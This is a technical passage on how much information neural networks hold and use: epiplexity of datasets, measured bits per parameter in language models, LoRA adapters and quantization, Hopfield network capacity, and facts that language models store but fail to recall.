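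Suppose a network trains on a million tokens, and its loss is 10 bits per token for the first 100,000, 6 bits for the next 400,000 and 5 bits for the rest. The area under the loss curve and above the final loss is 100,000 × 5 + 400,000 × 1 = 900,000 bits. The area would be zero for coin tosses, because the loss never falls, and small for a repeated phrase, because the loss drops almost immediately.

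This method is convenient because every training run produces a loss curve, but it isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper limit from another, and the result need not be an upper limit. It also doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit.

The second method, requential coding, uses two networks. A teacher learns from the real data, and a student learns from tokens that the teacher generates. The sender and the receiver both have an identical copy of the student, so the number of bits the sender needs to describe each token roughly equals the divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's. Once the student predicts as the teacher does, a token needs almost no bits. The sum over all tokens is the length of an actual message from which the receiver could rebuild the trained student.

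Finzi and colleagues found requential coding 2 to 10 times slower. *Requential Coding* (2026), which describes the method in full, reports that it takes 2.33 times the arithmetic and twice the memory of ordinary training. Prequential estimates of epiplexity are usually several times larger than requential ones, although the two tend to rank datasets similarly. An epiplexity figure therefore means little without the method, computing budget and amount of data used to obtain it.

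### Measurements on patterns, chess, text and images

The most controlled experiment used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify a complete rule. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead, and compared three rules:

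| Rule | Course of training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Loss falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Loss doesn't fall | Almost none | Highest |
| 54 | Loss keeps falling slowly | High | Medium |

Rules 15, 30 and 54 each take eight bits to write down, and the computer does the same amount of work to apply each one. Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, Rule 30 produces apparent noise, and Rule 54 produces patterns that a model can keep learning from for a long time.

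The order of the data also matters. The researchers formatted Lichess chess games in two ways, with the moves either before or after the final position. Working out the moves from the final position requires a better grasp of the board than the reverse, which is routine. With enough computing power, putting the final position first gave higher epiplexity and higher time-bounded entropy. After further training on 50,000 examples, a model trained in this order did about as well on chess puzzles as one trained with the moves first, and significantly better at judging which side was ahead.

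The researchers compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, using models of up to 160 million parameters. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images contained the most information, but more than 99% of it was random detail, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels. Even in text, learnable structure was a tiny fraction of the total information.

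For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues used published scaling laws, which are formulas for how loss falls as models and datasets grow. With unlimited computing power and D tokens, their estimate becomes

S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1 − β)

where β and D₀ describe how quickly more data reduces the loss. Inserting the paper's constants for a trillion tokens and converting to bits gives these results:

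| Data | Epiplexity, billion bits | Time-bounded entropy, billion bits | Epiplexity's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 | 2,660 | 3.3% |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 5 | 3,330 | 0.15% |
| Images, 32 × 32 patch codes | 14 | 4,800 | 0.3% |
| Video, patch codes | 7 | 1,660 | 0.4% |

A patch code replaces a small piece of a picture with the closest match from a fixed list, which discards much of the fine detail.

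The text figure is about 11 GB. A trillion tokens at three to four characters each take up 3 to 4 TB as plain text, so if only learnable structure counts as useful, the encoding efficiency is about 0.3% to 0.4%. Even that is probably too high, because these figures come from the prequential method. They also extrapolate the scaling laws well beyond the experiments used to derive them. The ranking of text above images is more reliable, because the smaller requential experiment produced the same ranking.

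### Structure and usefulness

Finzi and colleagues emphasise that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, regardless of what the structure is about. A model can therefore learn a great deal that is irrelevant to a particular task. For example, a network trained on a billion chess games has learned plenty of structure but would not help the law firm.

Information outside epiplexity can still be useful. In the invented biographies, each birth date is chosen at random, so Anya's counts as time-bounded entropy, but someone filling in her passport application still needs it. Learnable structure is therefore a poor definition of "useful" for a system that has to look things up, though it is a reasonable one for a system that has to handle new problems.

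In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tested whether higher epiplexity leads to better performance on new tasks, a claim they called "largely untested". They trained separate models of 124 million parameters on five kinds of text. Epiplexity correlated strongly with average accuracy on seven other tasks (r = 0.88), but with only five data points, the result is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05).

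They also built a system that picks training text for its expected gain in epiplexity. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, it raised average accuracy from 42.2% to 43.3%, while an earlier selection method reached 42.8%. For a model with 124 million parameters, its lead over the earlier method was only 0.1 percentage points, within the variation between runs. These gains are modest. Two of the researchers, Shikai Qiu and Andrew Gordon Wilson, had also worked on the original epiplexity paper.

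In another test, *PRECOCIAL* (2026) trained small networks on data from computer programs, then on Wikipedia text. Programs with higher epiplexity tended to produce networks that later predicted the text better (a rank correlation of −0.64 between epiplexity and a measure of prediction error). The randomness left in the programs' data did not predict the networks' performance. But epiplexity was much less useful for choosing between similar programs. In two of three automated searches for good programs, the final program gave better results than an earlier candidate with higher epiplexity. So far, the measure looks more useful for choosing between broad kinds of data than between similar programs.

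### AlphaZero and the structure that computation creates

Information content is at most the raw capacity, but useful information can exceed information content. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, is an example. It reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is also short, but the resulting network has tens of millions of parameters.

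If the programmers fix every random choice with a seed, the rules, the algorithm and the seed form a short program that outputs the finished network, so the network's information content is tiny. But a player who has only the rules would need an enormous amount of computation to derive the network's knowledge of openings and positions from them. For any player who can't do that much computation, the network contains far more learnable structure than its information content suggests. In such cases, learnable structure isn't a "part" of the information content.

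Raw capacity remains a limit. The sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy can't exceed the raw length of the data by more than a small constant, because a program can always treat every string as equally likely. AlphaZero's knowledge came from computation, but the network still has to be stored. Finzi and colleagues didn't measure the network's epiplexity, so the number of parameters shows only how much it could hold, and some of that capacity may hold nothing useful.

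Playing chess perfectly takes less storage than playing it well in a reasonable amount of time. Minimax, a short program, could find the best move in any position by examining every possible continuation, but the time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the board. AlphaZero's network is useful because it helps find good moves in far less time.

A reader may also need to learn structure that was never used to produce the data. Finzi and colleagues give an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader has to work backwards from the clues to predict the murderer's name. In a related experiment, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities, and a model was shown only part of the table. The model learned to use the visible part and estimate the rest from the sequence,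 which the program never had to do. Epiplexity was higher than when the model saw the whole table or none of it.

A program can learn a lot about financial crises from a market simulator, but *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the epiplexity of the simulated data can collapse if the program also receives the simulator's source code and has enough computing power to run it. Knowing the rules of chess, by contrast, doesn't reduce the computation a full search requires.

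Finzi and colleagues observed such a collapse with Rule 54. Models with little computing power predicted the row 64 steps ahead by learning the patterns that travel along it and collide, and their epiplexity rose as they received more power. Beyond a certain point, a model that wrote out every fourth row before the last one did better, probably because it had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. The estimated epiplexity then dropped abruptly. The researchers expect this to be rare with natural data, where a comparable shortcut might mean simulating the underlying physics. Where there is enough computing power to use a shortcut, though, the machine that stores less structure may predict better.

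## How many bits a neural network keeps in each parameter

A network's file size limits how much information it can hold. To measure how much it does hold, researchers train it on data with a known information content, calculate how much of that information can be recovered from its predictions, and divide by the number of parameters. The two best-known studies found about 2 bits per parameter for facts and about 3.6 for random strings. A parameter usually takes up 16 or 32 bits during training, so most of the raw capacity holds no information that these methods measure.

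### Memorising random strings

Ordinary text is a poor test of memory, because a model can predict sentences it has never seen. If a model predicts "Paris" after "The capital of France is", it may have memorized that exact sentence or learned the fact from others. *How much can language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "unintended memorization", which is information about a particular dataset, from "generalization", which is information about the process that generated the data.

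A model trained on random strings cannot generalise, because knowing one string doesn't help predict another. It can therefore predict a string better than chance only if its parameters hold information about that string.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the method with strings of 64 tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities. One token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string takes 704 bits. If a trained model assigns the string a probability P, then

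memorised bits = 704 − log₂(1/P)

with negative results counted as zero. Suppose the model's predictions make it possible to encode a string in 104 bits. The model has then memorised 600 bits of it. As a check, Tan and colleagues also scored 1,024 random strings that their models hadn't seen, and the saving was always below a quarter of a bit per string.

A model may memorise all of a small dataset, so the researchers try larger and larger datasets until the number of bits memorised stops rising. They call the largest number the model's capacity. In one of Tan and colleagues' tests, the datasets contained 1.4, 2.9 and 5.8 million bits, and the trained parameters held 620,000, 620,000 and 653,000 of them, so four times as much data increased the amount stored by only 5%.

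Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter for models built like GPT. They trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. On datasets of increasing size, the models memorised more until they reached capacity, after which unintended memorisation fell and the models began to generalise.

Doubling the storage for each parameter from 16 to 32 bits increased the mean capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. If every memorised bit counts as useful, the encoding efficiency fell from 22% to 12%.

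One model had 6.86 million parameters. At 32 bits each, they took up about 27 MB, but the model could memorise only about 3.4 MB of random data. Judging its memory by its file size would therefore overestimate it about eightfold.

### Memorising facts about invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier measured how much models store using facts instead of strings, which they took from their biographies of invented people. They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. Only the facts count towards the total number of bits, so even perfectly predicting the phrase "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" adds nothing.

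Their method gives a lower limit on the information in the parameters. Suppose a model can name the university of each of a million people, and there are 300 universities. There are 300^1,000,000 possible sets of answers. The parameters must have at least that many possible settings, because otherwise two different sets of answers would produce the same model, and it would be wrong about one of them. The model therefore holds at least 1,000,000 × log₂ 300 bits, or about 8.2 million. This argument works only if the data is random. If the answers were fixed in advance, a programmer could write them into the program, and the model would need no parameters.

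Real models are rarely certain. A model that gives the right university a probability of one half is still 1 bit short of identifying it, so it gets credit for 7.2 of the 8.2 bits. The full formula is

R = N × [(log₂ N₀ − name loss) + (log₂ S₀ − fact loss)] ÷ P

where N is the number of people, N₀ the 160 million possible names, S₀ the number of possible combinations of facts, and P the number of parameters. The losses are the average numbers of bits that the model still needs to identify a name and the facts that go with it.

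The name loss can't fall to zero, because the model has no way to predict whose biography comes next. With a million people, even a perfect model has a loss of 19.9 bits per name, which leaves 7.3 bits per name that count as stored. Adding the 47.6 bits of facts per person gives a total of about 55 million bits for a million people. At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs about 27 million parameters to store them.

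Allen-Zhu and Li found that models reached at least 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and no model exceeded 2.3. Models that had to learn no more than 1.8 bits per parameter learned almost everything. It made little difference whether a model was deep and narrow or shallow and wide.

An exposure is one appearance of a fact, usually in new wording, so a single pass through a large collection of text can include a thousand exposures to the same fact. After 100 exposures, the best models held about 1 bit per parameter. A model trained on 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000 therefore needs about twice as many parameters to hold the same information.

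The researchers also removed the models' MLP layers, which process each token's position separately and which other researchers had described as where facts are stored. After 1,000 exposures, the remaining layers still held nearly 2 bits per parameter. After 100 exposures, removing the MLP layers cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.

"Mixture of experts" models contain many small sub-networks and send each token to one or two of them, so they use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a design with 32 experts per layer that used 8.8% of its parameters at a time. Counting all of its parameters, its capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's, because parameters that are not used for one token can still store facts needed for another.

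At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 GB. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined, which they put at 20.5 billion words. That is true only if those words carry less than 0.7 bits of knowledge each on average. The sample biography carries about 0.9 bits per word, so a lower figure is plausible for prose that often repeats itself, but nobody has measured it. The claim also covers only the facts in the text, while the text itself would contain more than 100 billion bits at about one bit per character.

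### Why the figures differ

The 2-bit and 3.6-bit figures come from different data and different ways of counting. Every token in a random string counts toward the total, but a model trained on biographies must also learn English phrases, the spelling of names and the lists of employers and universities, none of which count toward it.

Varied wording does not seem to be another explanation, even though it gives a model more to learn. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person one fixed biography, the capacity fell slightly. They suggest that the models wasted space on memorising the sentences.

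Longer training raises the measured capacity. Tan and colleagues measured 14% to 34% less capacity after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000. Training length doesn't obviously explain the gap either, because Morris and colleagues trained each model for a million steps, and Allen-Zhu and Li's longest run was about as long.

Different methods of calculation can give different capacity estimates for the same networks. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained small networks on the same kind of biographies and compared two training schedules. The better schedule increased one low-precision network's capacity 2.7-fold by the biography formula, but only 1.2-fold by a method based on Morris and colleagues' work.

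*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports a more extreme result. It adapts the random-string method to small two-layer networks, each of which read four symbols and had to recall a single random label. These networks gained only about 0.785 bits of capacity per added parameter, less than a quarter of the usual 3.6, so the usual figure does not hold for every network and task. None of these studies varied one factor at a time, so it remains unclear how much each factor contributes.

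### Junk in the training data

A network that could hold 2 bits per parameter may hold far fewer useful bits if much of its training data is junk. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with junk biographies of 100 million other invented people, so that seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk. The model still saw each useful fact 100 times, as it had without the junk, but its capacity for useful facts fell by as much as a factor of 20, from about 1 bit per parameter to about 0.05. If each parameter is stored in 16 bits, the share of storage that encodes useful facts falls from about 6% to 0.3%.

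It would be natural to assume that the junk had filled up the network, but it hadn't. Each person in the junk appeared so rarely, about 0.2 times on average in one test, that the model learned almost nothing about them. The junk instead slowed down the learning of useful facts. More training recovered much of the loss:

| Exposures to each useful fact, with junk | Capacity compared with 100 exposures and no junk |
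|---|---|
| 100 | 20 times lower |
| 300 | 3 times lower |
| 600 | 1.5 times lower |
| 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |

When the extra junk biographies repeatedly covered the same 1,000 people, the model learned the useful facts as well as it had without those biographies.

Putting a special token at the start of every useful biography also reduced the loss of capacity at 100 exposures, from 20-fold to 2-fold. At 300 exposures, capacity matched that of a model trained on 100 exposures without junk. The model learned from the data alone that biographies with the token were worth remembering. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers could get a similar benefit by adding the name of the source website, such as wikipedia.org, to each piece of training text.

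### Adapters

People often customise a model by training a small set of extra parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The most common method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A layer's parameters form a table, and LoRA adds a correction to this table, computed by multiplying two much thinner tables. For a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the thinnest correction, of rank 1, needs 2,000 new parameters instead of a million. Higher ranks need proportionally more.

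Tan and colleagues measured how many random bits such adapters can hold. The results below are for a model with 2.2 million parameters after 256,000 training steps:

| Parameters trained | Number | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2,200,000 | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
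| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Prompt tuning | 36,000 | 0.19 |

The figure for the whole model is close to Morris and colleagues' 3.83 bits per parameter at 32-bit precision, so it is a useful replication by a different team.

Four of the methods each train roughly 37,000 parameters, yet the most efficient holds 16 times as much as the least. Prompt tuning holds the least. It trains 190 lists of numbers placed before the text and leaves every layer unchanged. Adapters on attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, hold a third less than adapters on MLP layers. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because an MLP adapter changes the current position directly, while an attention adapter works through averages over earlier positions.

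How much an adapter can store also depends on the scale of the unchanged model's outputs. In a shorter test, an adapter held 2.80 bits per parameter on a pretrained model but only 0.71 on a model with random parameters. The random model's outputs were too small to give any token a probability above about 2%, so the adapter could never make a confident prediction. After the researchers added one trainable number to scale the outputs, the adapter on the random model held 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than on a pretrained model with the same addition. The original gap was therefore not evidence that an adapter's capacity depends on what the pretrained model has learned.

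After 16,000 training steps, a rank-1 adapter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model held 2.0 bits per trained parameter, and the figure was still rising. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model, with about 40 million parameters in the adapter, could hold at least 80 million bits, or 10 MB. They were interested in privacy because people share adapters trained on material such as clinical notes, and 10 MB could store many notes.

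### Storing parameters in fewer bits

If a network holds only 2 to 4 bits per parameter, it might seem safe to quantize it to 4 bits, which means rounding each parameter to one of 16 values.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models at 16 bits per parameter and rounded the parameters afterwards. At 8 bits, the models lost almost nothing, even when they were filled to capacity. At 4 bits, capacity fell from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. The share of stored bits that encoded useful information therefore rose from 12.5% at 16 bits to 25% at 8 bits, then fell to 17.5% at 4 bits.

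They suspected that training at low precision would give better 4-bit models, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar tested this. The results below, in bits per parameter, are for a network of about 27 million parameters. The ranges cover several rounding methods in the middle column and two training schedules in the last:

| Storage per parameter | Rounded after training | Trained at that precision |
|---|---|---|
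| 16 bits | – | 1.64–1.72 |
| 8 bits | 1.67–1.71 | 1.59–1.68 |
| 4 bits | 0.12–0.17 | 1.00–1.23 |
| 3 bits | 0 | 0.55–0.90 |
| 1.58 bits (three possible values) | 0 | 0.16–0.41 |

Some of the storage figures are approximate, because the researchers kept the input and output layers of every low-precision network at 4 bits.

Rounding to 4 bits after training did far more damage here than in Allen-Zhu and Li's tests. The two teams used different networks and software, so the reason isn't clear. Training at 4 bits preserved most of the capacity. With the better of the two schedules, the network was about 31% efficient, compared with 11% for the 16-bit network, so each bit on disk held nearly three times as much information.

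Other studies also favour about 4 bits, although they judge models by their prediction errors and not by stored facts. *QuEST* (2025) reports stable training with parameters as small as 1 bit, but the best balance between size and accuracy was at about 4. These studies often express the cost of low precision as an "effective" number of parameters:

effective parameters = actual parameters × f(bits)

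Here f rises towards 1 as precision increases. *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) describes earlier work by Tanishq Kumar and colleagues, who found that a model trained at low precision behaves like a smaller model trained at high precision. In *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), f flattens out, so each additional bit raises it by less than the one before. This fits the small gain Morris and colleagues found between 16 and 32 bits.

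However, a moderate difference in prediction error can accompany a large difference in measured capacity. With a standard training schedule, Paudel and Sheshappanavar's 27-million-parameter network with three-valued parameters had 1.6 times the perplexity, a common measure of error in predicting text, of the 16-bit version, but only one-eleventh of its measured capacity. The three-valued network had reached a higher capacity earlier in training and then lost most of it.

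The researchers traced this collapse to one word in each biography, the month of birth. Neither the low-precision nor the 16-bit networks learned to predict it better than chance. Late in training, the low-precision networks began to assign extremely high probabilities to particular months, usually the wrong ones. The capacity formula subtracts a large penalty for confident mistakes, which cancelled much of the credit for other facts. The collapse disappeared when the researchers removed the month from the biographies or made it predictable from the person's first name.

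The networks still predicted the other facts about as well as before the collapse. Paudel and Sheshappanavar acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the drop was lost knowledge, so the lowest figure in their table, 0.16 bits, may understate what the network still held.

### What the spare precision does during training

A trained network can often work without most of its parameters' precision, but training requires it. Suppose a 4-bit parameter can hold only multiples of 0.1, such as 0.5 and 0.6, and each training step would change it by only 0.0005. If the computer rounds the result every time, a parameter that starts at 0.5 stays there however long training continues.

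With more digits, the changes can add up. After a hundred steps in the same direction, the parameter reaches 0.55, and any further increase would make it round to 0.6. If half the steps go up and half go down, it stays near 0.5, as it should when the data gives no consistent reason to move it. The extra digits store a running total of small pieces of evidence, much like the spare room that Byrnes thinks a learner needs.

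Training at 4 bits therefore usually involves keeping a more precise copy of each parameter. The program rounds this copy to make a prediction, calculates a correction, and applies it to the unrounded copy. When training ends, the program can discard the precise copy. AdamW, the training algorithm in most of these experiments, also keeps two running averages for each parameter. If the parameter and both averages take 32 bits each, training uses 96 bits per parameter to produce a network that holds 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

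Paudel and Sheshappanavar found some direct evidence that precision early in training matters. They trained one network at 16 bits, then at 8, then at 4, and finally with three possible values. It reached a higher capacity than a network trained with three values throughout, although both used the same learning rates, which set the size of each correction. Shortening the final period of low learning rates helped even more, so precision was not the only problem.

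An engineer can't keep the 2 useful bits in each parameter and delete the other 14, because 2 bits is an average over the whole network and the information may depend on fine differences among many parameters. That would explain why rounding each parameter to 4 bits after training removed more than 90% of the measured capacity in Paudel and Sheshappanavar's network, even though the network held less than 2 bits per parameter. Kumar and colleagues also found that rounding does more harm to models trained on more data, perhaps because they have more fine detail to lose.

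Unused capacity can speed up learning as well. Song and Ye measured how many passes through a random dataset their networks needed to memorise it. If f is the dataset's information content divided by the network's estimated capacity, the number of passes is roughly

12 × e^(11.1 × f)

By this formula, a network needs about 37 passes if the data would fill a tenth of its capacity, but about 3,100 if it would fill half. The formula was fitted only to small networks and covers values of f up to about 0.5. Within that range, a network that looks much too large for a dataset may be the one that memorises it quickly with the least computation.

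### What capacity leaves out

These experiments used small networks. Allen-Zhu and Li's largest had 500 million parameters, and one of their larger runs took 8.5 days on 64 high-end graphics processors. Their result held steady from 1 million parameters upwards, which is good reason to expect something similar in somewhat larger models, but weaker evidence for exactly 2 bits per parameter in a model a thousand times as large, trained on text that wasn't designed to be easy to measure.

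The data also had to be artificial. Real text mixes facts, grammar, repetition and patterns of reasoning, and a network may use the same parameters for all of them. Counting how many random bits a network can memorise doesn't show which of these it has learned from real text, or how much space each takes up.

A network can store far less information than its capacity allows. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit addition problems. At 2 bits per parameter, it could have held 4.4 million bits. Training raised the model's accuracy on new problems from 77% to about 95%, but the adapter stored only about 193 bits specific to the 2,000 examples. That figure excludes whatever it learned about addition in general.

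The training method also affected how much the model stored. A model trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tried several answers and was rewarded for correct ones, was about as accurate as a model shown the answers, but it stored only about 57 bits specific to the examples. When the researchers hid random two-digit codes in the training data, the model trained on the answers stored 92% of the information in the codes. The model trained with rewards stored none, because it almost never guessed a code and so was almost never rewarded for one.

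A network with enough room to memorise all its training data may learn a rule instead. Song and Ye trained networks on division in a number system that wraps around at a prime such as 113, like hours on a clock. The 6,328 training answers would contain about 43,000 bits if they were random. The smallest networks to master the task had an estimated capacity slightly below that, and they also solved nearly all of the unseen problems. Somewhat larger networks could have memorised every answer, but they too learned the rule without memorising the answers first. Memorisation consistently came first only in still larger networks, starting at roughly the size where it became faster than learning the rule.

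## Information that is stored but cannot be retrieved

A disk retrieves data by address. Given a block number, it returns the exact bits last written there. People rarely ask questions in that form. A lawyer who wants to know whether any contract lets the client cancel early can't name the block that holds the answer. She needs retrieval by content, which starts from part of an item, or from something related to it, and finds the rest.

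Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, gives the example of a memory that holds a reference to a physics article by Kramers and Wannier. The fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should be enough to retrieve the whole reference, and an ideal memory would retrieve it even if the name were misspelled "Vannier".

A memory's useful capacity is limited to what can be retrieved by content, because a program doing a task starts with a question rather than a block number. If the program can get from questions to only a tenth of the blocks on a disk, the disk's useful capacity is at most a tenth of its size, even though the program could read any block perfectly if given its number.

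### The Hopfield network

The simplest model of retrieval by content is the network that Hopfield described in the same article. It has N neurons, each with a value of +1 or −1. A pattern is one setting of all the neurons, so a random pattern contains N bits. Every pair of neurons, i and j, shares one weight:

wᵢⱼ = Σ xᵢxⱼ, summed over all stored patterns

Each pattern adds 1 to the weight between two neurons if they have the same value in that pattern, and subtracts 1 if they differ. If two neurons match in 80 patterns and differ in 58, the weight between them is 22. Every pattern changes every weight, so no weight stores only one pattern.

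To recall a pattern, the user sets the neurons to a damaged version of it. The neurons then update one at a time. Each multiplies the other neurons' values by the weights it shares with them, adds the results, and becomes +1 if the total is positive or −1 if it is negative. The process ends when no neuron changes any more.

Hopfield simulated a network of 30 neurons that stored 5 patterns. When the starting state had up to 5 wrong neurons, the network reached the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time. With 12 wrong neurons, it did so about 20% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance. When he started the network from random states, about 10% of runs ended in stable states that had no obvious connection to any stored pattern.

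The patterns interfere with one another. Suppose a network of 1,000 neurons holds 138 random patterns and starts in one of them. At each neuron, that pattern contributes 999 to the total in the correct direction. The other 137 patterns together contribute a random amount, typically about 370 (the square root of 137 × 999). The random part outweighs the correct part at about 3 or 4 neurons. Those neurons flip and cause a few more errors, but the network settles close to the pattern. With 200 patterns, the random part grows to about 446 and flips about a dozen neurons. Their errors cause further errors, and the network drifts far from the pattern.

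In *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) calculated that recall in a very large network breaks down at about 0.138 patterns per neuron. Just below that limit, about 1.5% of the neurons in a recalled pattern are wrong. The calculation uses an approximation, and the true limit may be slightly higher. Hopfield's simulations had suggested about 0.15.

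For 1,000 neurons, the limit is 138 patterns of 1,000 bits each, or 138,000 bits. The network has 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 weights, so it holds about 0.28 bits per weight. But each weight can have any of 139 values, and storing it in a simple format takes 8 bits, so the weights take up about 4 million bits.

The result is lower after accounting for recall errors. When 1.5% of the recalled bits are wrong and nobody knows which ones, each recalled bit carries only 0.89 bits of information. Nearly error-free recall requires storing fewer than N ÷ (2 ln N) patterns, which is 72 for 1,000 neurons.

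| What counts as useful | Useful bits | Bits per weight | Encoding efficiency at 8 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 138 patterns, errors ignored | 138,000 | 0.28 | 3.5% |
| 138 patterns, errors deducted | 122,500 | 0.25 | 3.1% |
| 72 patterns, almost no errors | 72,000 | 0.14 | 1.8% |

A plain list of the 138 patterns would fit in 17 kilobytes, while the network's weights take up 500. A program could also find the closest match to a damaged pattern by comparing it with each entry in the list. That takes 138,000 single-bit comparisons, whereas the network needs about a million multiplications to update every neuron once.

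The weights of a network that recalls stored patterns contain more information than the network can retrieve. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2024) calculates the information in the weights without running the recall process. Capacity measured this way grows faster than linearly with the number of neurons, but the number of patterns the network can recall grows only linearly.

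A Hopfield network given more patterns than it can hold can't recall any of them, old or new, whereas a full disk rejects new files but keeps the old ones. Hopfield addressed this by limiting every weight to between −3 and 3, so that the network keeps recent patterns and gradually loses old ones. He also tried storing only the sign of each weight, which takes a single bit, and this reduced the number of patterns by only about a third. In simulations with 100 neurons, about 5,000 one-bit weights held about 1,250 bits, an efficiency of 25%.

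Published capacities depend on how researchers count the connections. *Information capacity of a network of spiking neurons* (2019) divides the stored bits by N², which counts the connection between each pair of neurons twice. By that convention, the Hopfield network holds 0.138 bits per connection instead of 0.28.

Other storage rules hold more patterns. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) describes the pseudo-inverse rule, which can store as many patterns as there are neurons, or 1,000 patterns in a network of 1,000 neurons. At that limit, however, the rule connects each neuron only to itself, so the network returns any input unchanged and can't correct errors in it.

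Some newer Hopfield networks can store a number of patterns that grows exponentially with the number of neurons, according to *Modern Hopfield Networks for graph embedding*. These networks have an extra layer with its own weights, so storing more patterns per neuron need not mean storing more bits per weight. According to *The storage capacity of Potts models for semantic memory retrieval*, it is "widely believed, though not proved" that memories of this general type hold at most a fraction of a bit per connection. Language models hold more than that per parameter, but they fail to recall some of what they hold.

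### Facts that a language model stores but can't recall

When a language model gives a wrong answer, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two cases in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

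Researchers tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the text that preceded the fact on Wikipedia, typically about 100 words, and having it supply the missing name. They tested recall with four questions that omitted this text. The answer to two was the club, and the answer to the other two was the band. The model attempted each question eight times and passed if most of its gradable answers were right.

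GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% when they had to answer immediately. When they could first write out intermediate reasoning ("thinking"), they failed on 11% to 12%. The newest models in the test, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, came out in late 2025, so current models may do better.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A model got credit for storing a fact if it passed either of two storage tests, but for recalling it only if it passed all four questions. The scoring doesn't explain why the gap was so much wider for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones.

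Thinking let models designed for it recall 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had first missed, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. If thinking had only improved their guesses, the two rates should have been closer.

Larger models store more facts, but they can fail to recall many of the additional ones. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion, while the share that a model had stored but couldn't recall without thinking rose to as much as 40%. An estimate based on storage would count all of those facts.

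The same caution applies to the measured capacity of 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li say the facts in their models can be flexibly extracted through questions, but they calculated this capacity from how well the models predict the text of the biographies. That method is closer to Calderon and colleagues' storage test than to their recall test.

### Facts that work in only one direction

A printed phone book gives the number for any name within seconds, but finding the name for a number means reading the whole book. Language models have a similar weakness, which researchers call the reversal curse. A model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to answer a question that starts from B.

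A model that has seen a fact in only one order can fail almost completely to retrieve it in the other. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters on statements like "Alice's husband is Bob". Its success rate on questions like "Who is Bob's wife?" was close to zero. A different mix of training data raised it to 50%.

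*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes reversal failures to the order of the words in the training data. Models trained on both orders became almost equally accurate in both directions, so the failures probably don't come from a poor understanding of marriage.

Large commercial models do much better on reversed questions, probably because their training data states many facts in both directions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when Calderon and colleagues asked in the original direction and 74% when they asked in reverse. Letting the model think before answering reduced the gap from 9 percentage points to 2.

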